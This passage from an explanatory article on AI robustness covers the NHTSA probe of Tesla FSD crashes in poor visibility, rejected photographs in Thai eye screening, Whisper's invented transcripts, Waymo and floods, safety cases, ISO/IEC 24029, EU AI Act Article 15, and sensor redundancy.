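Tesla's other main argument is that drivers are responsible. According to Newsday, the company has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly warns drivers the car can't drive itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times. But in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA suspected that drivers in the first four crashes might not have known they were responsible for choosing the operating domain. Topka (2025), writing as director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla how it reconciled its manuals, which require drivers to stay attentive with their hands on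 the wheel, with conflicting public statements. The July 2026 letter lists 15 examples of the company's messages, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Holding the driver responsible may settle who is to blame for a crash, but it does not show that the alert works. Low sun may blind a camera mounted elsewhere on the car while the driver sees the road well through a clean windscreen. Without an alert, even an attentive driver may not realise that the software no longer detects the vehicle ahead.

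Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. By December 2026, there appeared to be no public reply from Tesla, no recall and no closure of the investigation.

Much of Tesla's reply may stay secret. The company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply confidential in perpetuity, arguing that disclosure would help competitors (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). It repeated the request for a presentation on photon counting (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), another reply has no public version. Outside researchers therefore can't check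 the claim about glare or the estimate that the update might have affected three crashes.

Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November in which Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed control in bad weather. Tesla also says in the notes that driver monitoring is less strict in some of the faster driving modes. The nine crashes involved older versions of the software, so they are weak evidence about how often the new one fails.

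### Nine crashes without a rate

Calculating a failure rate from nine crashes requires knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility. The rate would be nine per million miles if they drove a million such miles, but a hundred times lower if they drove 100 million, which might compare well with human drivers, who also crash in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, including manual driving, but not by weather, so even complete answers would not establish the crash rate in fog. Even with the exact mileage, chance would make the estimate imprecise, because a count of nine is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 4 to 17.

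The count is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count also depends on the definition used. In 2024, NHTSA counted a crash if FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, but in 2026 it shortened this window to 15 seconds, which would exclude a crash where the driver took control 20 seconds before impact. Parts of the federal crash records are also redacted, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from them.

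Crash files also leave out successes, such as any time the detector recognised fog and the driver took over. The nine crashes show that the system can fail in this way on real roads, but not what share of foggy stretches it misses.

Establishing a cause is just as difficult. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in California, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. But Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, or that poor visibility played any part. In a laboratory, researchers could repeat the drive with and without fog, and with the driver awake and asleep. After a crash, engineers can at best replay the recorded video through different software. This may show that a newer version would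 have raised an alert two seconds earlier, but not whether the driver would have reacted to it.

### A refusal with a cost in Thai clinics

Refusing a poor input is often the safe choice, but someone has to deal with the consequences. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described such a case in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020). They observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes and a model checked the photographs for signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Patients could get a result during their visit instead of waiting weeks for a specialist to examine the photographs.

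The model rejected any photograph it could not grade reliably. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Poor lighting was a major reason. A good photograph of the retina needs a wide pupil, which requires a dark room, and most of the clinics could not darken a room properly. The same lighting had caused nurses less trouble before, because specialists could often use the photographs anyway.

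Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Among 1,000 patients with one photograph each, the model would reject about 214 photographs. If 10% of the patients need treatment and rejection is unrelated to the disease, about 193 of those 214 would have to travel to a specialist even though they don't need treatment. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected this kind of hardship.

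Accepting darker photographs would have saved patients journeys but probably increased the number of wrong answers, including missed disease. The team instead had specialists review the rejected photographs together with the patient's records before deciding whether a visit was necessary. The model seems to have been good when it gave an answer. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a trial with more than 7,000 patients in Thailand, in which the model found 91% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for local specialists.

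The observations in the clinics showed how often photographs were rejected, which accuracy tests could not show because developers usually remove ungradable photographs from test sets. The observations also included the total number of photographs, so a rejection rate can be calculated, whereas the Tesla crash files provide no comparable rate. This rate applies only to these clinics, and a clinic with good curtains to darken the room could have a much lower one.

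### Sentences that nobody spoke

Unlike the eye-screening model, which gave no result when it lacked evidence, speech recognisers can fill a gap with fluent text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that other companies have since built into their products. They used 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

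About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that had no basis in the recording. In one case, a remark about a boy and an umbrella became a passage about killing people. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about someone. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and was more common in recordings with long pauses. Competing services produced no comparable inventions on the recordings the researchers tried.

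The model fills a pause using language patterns it has learned, as it does when a door slam covers a word, even though a pause is not a distortion and there was nothing wrong with the microphone. These additions barely change the word error rate. If 1% of 20-word recordings gain an invented ten-word sentence, the rate rises by only half a percentage point. The sentence also reads naturally, so a doctor would have to listen to the recording to notice it. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which deleted the original audio.

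Koenecke and colleagues ran the first test in the spring of 2023. When they reran the affected recordings that December, most of the invented text was gone, probably because OpenAI had updated the service. Developers can also remove silent passages before transcription. In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), Yingzhi Wang and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input a network uses. They traced over 75% of the inventions on recordings without speech to three of the 20 heads in part of the network. Retraining those three cut the inventions by more than 80% and raised the word error rate on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 percentage points.

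The 1% figure therefore describes an old version and should not be applied to the transcription services of 2026. OpenAI published the model's weights, so some products may still run an early version, and the figure may be a fair guide to those. A hospital can test its own product by running it on recordings with long pauses and comparing the text with the audio.

### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo operates taxis without a human driver, so the company has to decide when conditions are too bad to drive in. Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars handle rain, fog and sandstorms. They combine cameras, radar and lidar, and clean and heat their sensors automatically. Waymo also says that it limits its service according to local conditions.

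In May 2026, some Waymo cars drove onto flooded roads. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage from Atlanta of one car standing in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo also recalled vehicles because of the software problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* gives the number recalled as "more than 3,000" in one place and "nearly 4,000" in another. The company tightened its weather restrictions and began developing more software safeguards.

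Standing water is a hazard in the scene, not a sensor distortion, so a sharp photograph of a flooded street is a clean input. The correct response is to stop or turn around, but a model that withstands every corruption in ImageNet-C could still mistake the flood for a wet road and drive into it. Depth is especially hard to judge because 10 centimetres of muddy water can look much like 60. Heavy rain can also blur the cameras, but the news reports do not establish whether that contributed.

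In November 2026, several Waymo taxis stalled in San Francisco during heavy rain, and the company stopped its service for a day. The following week, it suspended service in the Bay Area at 4 a.m. on a Monday, ahead of forecast storms and coastal flooding. The suspension meant the cars never had to recognise a flood, but it left passengers without service, and nobody can tell how many cars would have failed on the road.

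A forecast helps with a storm that covers a whole city and arrives with hours of warning, but not with a patch of dust behind a lorry or low sun at the end of a tunnel, which a car may meet within seconds. In those cases, a driverless car needs to detect for itself when its sensor data has degraded. Because it has no driver to alert, it then has to slow down or stop safely using whatever its sensors can still detect.

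## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

Regulators and standards bodies don't demand a guarantee that covers every input, because no test or proof does. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC note in their technical report TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee performance, and that mathematical validation usually needs approximations because the inputs have so many dimensions. Regulators and standards bodies instead usually let a manufacturer limit its claim to an operating domain, support the claim with several kinds of evidence, and plan for conditions outside the domain.

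### A safety case for a camera in rain

Manufacturers often present the combined evidence as a safety case. The British defence standard 00-56 describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

Suppose a carmaker claims that its emergency braking protects pedestrians in daylight, at up to 50 km/h and in rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour. The car needs half a second to process the images and apply the brakes, and then slows at 5 m/s² on a wet road. At 50 km/h, it travels about 7 metres before braking and 19 metres while braking, or 26 metres in total. The carmaker therefore requires the camera to detect a pedestrian at least 30 metres away, and divides its claim into six smaller ones.

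| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 30 metres is early enough | Braking tests on wet roads | Tyres may be worn, or a pedestrian may step out 15 metres ahead |
| In this rain, the camera detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians in time | 2,995 encounters in real rain without a miss | Many encounters may come from the same few storms |
| Rare combinations, such as rain and low sun, are no worse | Recorded drives with synthetic rain and glare | Synthetic rain may not resemble drops on a real windscreen |
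| Slight sensor noise does not hide a pedestrian | Proofs for small changes to 1,000 recorded frames | The proofs cover neither other frames nor water on the glass |
| The car recognises heavier rain and warns the driver in time | 299 drives into heavier rain, all recognised | The car may still miss up to 1% of such cases, and spray from a lorry may blind the camera in light rain |
| The carmaker will find problems that its tests missed | Recordings of hard braking from cars in use | A missed pedestrian may leave no record if the driver brakes gently |

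The stated rain intensity also needs an averaging period. If 10 millimetres fall in 15 minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is within the limit, even though the car drove through rain falling at 40 millimetres per hour. The carmaker should therefore average over about a minute and test whether the car can recognise when the rain exceeds the limit.

Small doubts about each claim add up. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the six claims is 74% sure that all of them are true if the doubts are independent, and may be only 70% sure if they are not. Some claims matter more than others. If the noise proofs turn out to be faulty, the tests in real rain still support the argument. But if 30 metres is too short a distance, perfect detection at that distance will not prevent a collision.

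A safety case can also give false confidence to the people who write it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed serious hazards, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. A reviewer of the camera's safety case should therefore look for counter-evidence, such as a storm in which the camera repeatedly missed people in dark coats.

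### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series asks for

TR 24029-1 gives background information and sets no binding requirements. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no model can achieve if the phrase is taken literally. In practice, it describes a procedure for testing narrower goals:

1. State the robustness goals and choose metrics for them.
2. Plan the tests and write a protocol.
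3. Run the tests.
4. Analyse the results with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret the analysis.
6. Decide whether the model has met the goals, and return to an earlier step if it hasn't.

Robustness tests can be statistical, formal or empirical. Empirical tests include field trials and expert judgement. According to ISO/IEC, each method only partly indicates robustness, so developers usually combine them.

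The report gives "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as an example of a badly stated goal, because a network could meet it fully or not at all depending on the inputs. The report's improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and refers to a list of possible metrics, but it is still too vague to test because it doesn't state how strong the distortions are or how many errors are acceptable. The carmaker's goal of detecting 99.9% of pedestrians at 30 metres specifies both.

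Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full standard for formal methods. It requires developers to describe the domain using clearly defined attributes, such as the minimum size of a face in pixels. An analysis ends with a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard defines four properties that a developer can check. The table's example for sensitivity is invented, and the others are based on examples in the standard.

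| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the input varies within a domain | A picture of a car keeps the label "car" when rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the input varies | An estimate of the distance to the next car changes by at most 1 metre if no pixel value changes by more than 2 levels |
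| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most | The pixels with the most influence on the answer "vehicle" are on the wheels |
| Reachability | Whether a series of decisions can lead to certain states | A collision-avoidance network never steers an aircraft into a collision from the stated starting positions |

Stability suits classifiers, while sensitivity suits networks that output a number. Checking relevance can reveal that a model recognises a dog by its lead, which a stability test would miss. Relevance is also the most subjective of the four properties, and ISO/IEC recommends agreeing beforehand how to settle disagreements between experts, such as by a vote. Reachability concerns the whole sequence of decisions, as in the study of ACAS Xu by Krish and colleagues.

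A draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) covers statistical methods. It would require developers to document the domain and the expected distortions, and to set and justify pass marks before the assessment. They would have to test distortions separately where possible, and in "meaningful combinations". ImageNet-C alone has 470 billion combinations, so the assessment would depend heavily on who decides which ones are meaningful. Developers would also have to keep collecting representative data after release and repeat the assessment, more often for high-risk products.

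One of the draft's tests has the same weakness as the relative corruption error, because it measures only how far performance drops when conditions change. If the largest allowed drop is 5 percentage points, a model that falls from 60% accuracy in clear weather to 57% in fog passes, while one that falls from 95% to 88% fails. A developer can avoid this problem by also setting a minimum accuracy for foggy images.

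The 24029 documents leave such figures to the developer. A buyer who learns that a developer followed these documents knows something about the method but still has to ask for the domain, thresholds and results.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law does not set a numerical threshold either. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. This would include rain on a lens, while a separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, they must reduce the risk that its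 biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

The developer has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to include the level of robustness that the developer tested and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. A clinic could therefore expect a warning if an eye-screening model works poorly with dark photographs.

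*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is that the Act requires both accuracy and robustness but gives no rule for trading one against the other. If a training method such as S&D makes a network better on corrupted pictures but worse on clean ones, Article 15 does not specify whether the network trained with or without it is more "appropriate".

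The requirements do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Type of system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
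| High-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft | Mostly not directly; the laws for each sector are to include corresponding requirements |

Existing products have a further exemption. A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a medical system before August 2028 can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption avoids a sudden withdrawal of working products, but it may also discourage a manufacturer from retraining an old model to handle darker photographs if that would count as a significant change.

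Harmonised standards are supposed to make the Act's general wording more precise. If a developer follows one, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, but it appears to have still been a draft when the amendment passed. The European Parliament and Council gave delays in preparing standards as one reason for changing the Act.

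CEN-CENELEC has adopted TR 24029-1 as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). It is still a background report, so following it does not give a developer a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### How aviation and road standards differ

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and assumes the model stays fixed after approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

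For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when spray blocks a working camera's view. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components, including their training data. Neither is a law in itself, though regulators and courts may treat them as a measure of good practice.

| | EASA guidance | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown conditions | Show that the data represent the operating domain, and estimate performance on unseen data | Search for hazardous situations that nobody has listed | Look for gaps in the data and weaknesses in the model, and address them in a safety argument |
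| Monitoring during use | Check whether inputs stay inside the domain, and record data for further safety assessment | Collect reports from cars on the road and respond to new hazards | Watch for changes in the inputs, and reassess the model when it changes |
| Redundancy | Let a conventional backup take over if the model becomes unreliable | Add a different type of sensor, or restrict when the function is available | Use monitors or different models to catch errors |

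ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Suppose a camera fails to recognise pedestrians under large umbrellas. This is an unknown hazard until a test driver reports it, when it becomes a known one. After engineers retrain the model and confirm the improvement, the situation is known and no longer hazardous. Under the standard, developers aim to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable.

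Testers can measure how often they find new hazards, even though they cannot count those that remain unknown. If they find no new hazard in 3,000 hours of varied driving in rain, the zero-failure bound supports the claim that new ones appear less than once per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. This assumes that testers recognise a hazard when they encounter it. The bound does not show how serious the next hazard will be.

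Aviation can tolerate much less of this kind of discovery in service. For large aircraft, European rules require a catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, which usually means about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing cannot demonstrate such a rate for a neural network, as Butler and Finelli showed for software in general. A conventional backup is therefore especially valuable, but it helps only if something detects in time that the model has become unreliable.

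Cars are more numerous and operate in more varied conditions than most aircraft systems, so manufacturers can learn more from monitoring them. But monitoring reveals some hazards only after they have hurt someone, and crash reports alone, such as those in the NHTSA investigation of Tesla, do not give a failure rate.

### Redundant sensors as an argument

Redundant sensors are attractive because they appear to reduce the testing needed to show that failures are rare. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, the car misses only one pedestrian in a million, and the manufacturer could test each sensor about 3,000 times instead of testing the pair 3 million times.

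Shared conditions weaken this argument considerably. Suppose heavy spray accounts for 1% of encounters, and in spray each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians. For its overall rate to remain one in 1,000, each must miss about 0.05% in other conditions. Even if the misses are independent within each condition, the probability that both sensors miss the same pedestrian is

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025

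or 25 in a million, which is 25 times the rate that simple multiplication gives. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in spray, so a test with little spray would probably not reveal them.

The safety case therefore needs evidence about how the sensors fail together, especially in bad weather. In fog, for example, radar complements a camera better than lidar does. Two neural networks that process the same camera image provide less protection, because dirt on the lens affects both.

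Redundancy can also increase false alarms. If each sensor causes one needless emergency stop per 10,000 kilometres, a car that brakes when either detects something will make almost two. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove most false alarms, but the car would then miss a pedestrian whenever either sensor does. Having two sensors is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the manufacturer also explains how the car combines their outputs.

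### Operating domains in human terms

Critics of this approach object that people define an operating domain in terms such as "light fog", while a model responds to statistical patterns in pixel values. Two scenes that look equally foggy to a driver may be very different inputs for the model. ISO/IEC 24029-2 acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that valid ranges are fairly easy to state for inputs that have a meaning of their own, such as an aircraft's speed, but harder to state for the brightness of a single pixel.

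Specifying conditions in physical units instead of words, such as a visibility of at least 150 metres, still does not determine the pixel values. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a dark coat with a brightness of 40, seen from 50 metres away, rises to 141 if the fog's brightness is 200, but only to 72 at dusk, when the fog's brightness is 90. Exposure, headlights and water on the lens also change the values.

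EASA's guidance distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from the domain of the machine-learning component, which engineers can describe with quantities such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. The system can check these quantities while it runs, but a few image statistics cannot capture every important distortion. For example, a small spot of mud can hide a distant pedestrian while barely changing the average brightness of the image.

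The strongest defence of describing operating conditions in human terms is statistical. If testers draw a fair sample of pictures from everything that counts as "light fog" in use, the bound on the failure rate holds whatever patterns the model responds to. The description only has to tell testers where to collect pictures and drivers when to use the system. The criticism still applies if testers sample only the edge of the domain and assume that milder conditions are safer, which is not always true. In the parking study by Bellotti and colleagues, dangerous outputs were often most common at intermediate noise levels.

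Regulators can also specify what the system must do instead of naming weather conditions. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to declare how far ahead the car can detect other road users. For the original version of the function, limited to 60 km/h, the minimum is 46 metres. The car must also detect conditions that shorten this range and respond, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. This avoids the need to define light fog, but the car needs a reliable way to estimate its current range. It can't use pedestrians it has failed to detect, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as how far away it can still detect lane markings.
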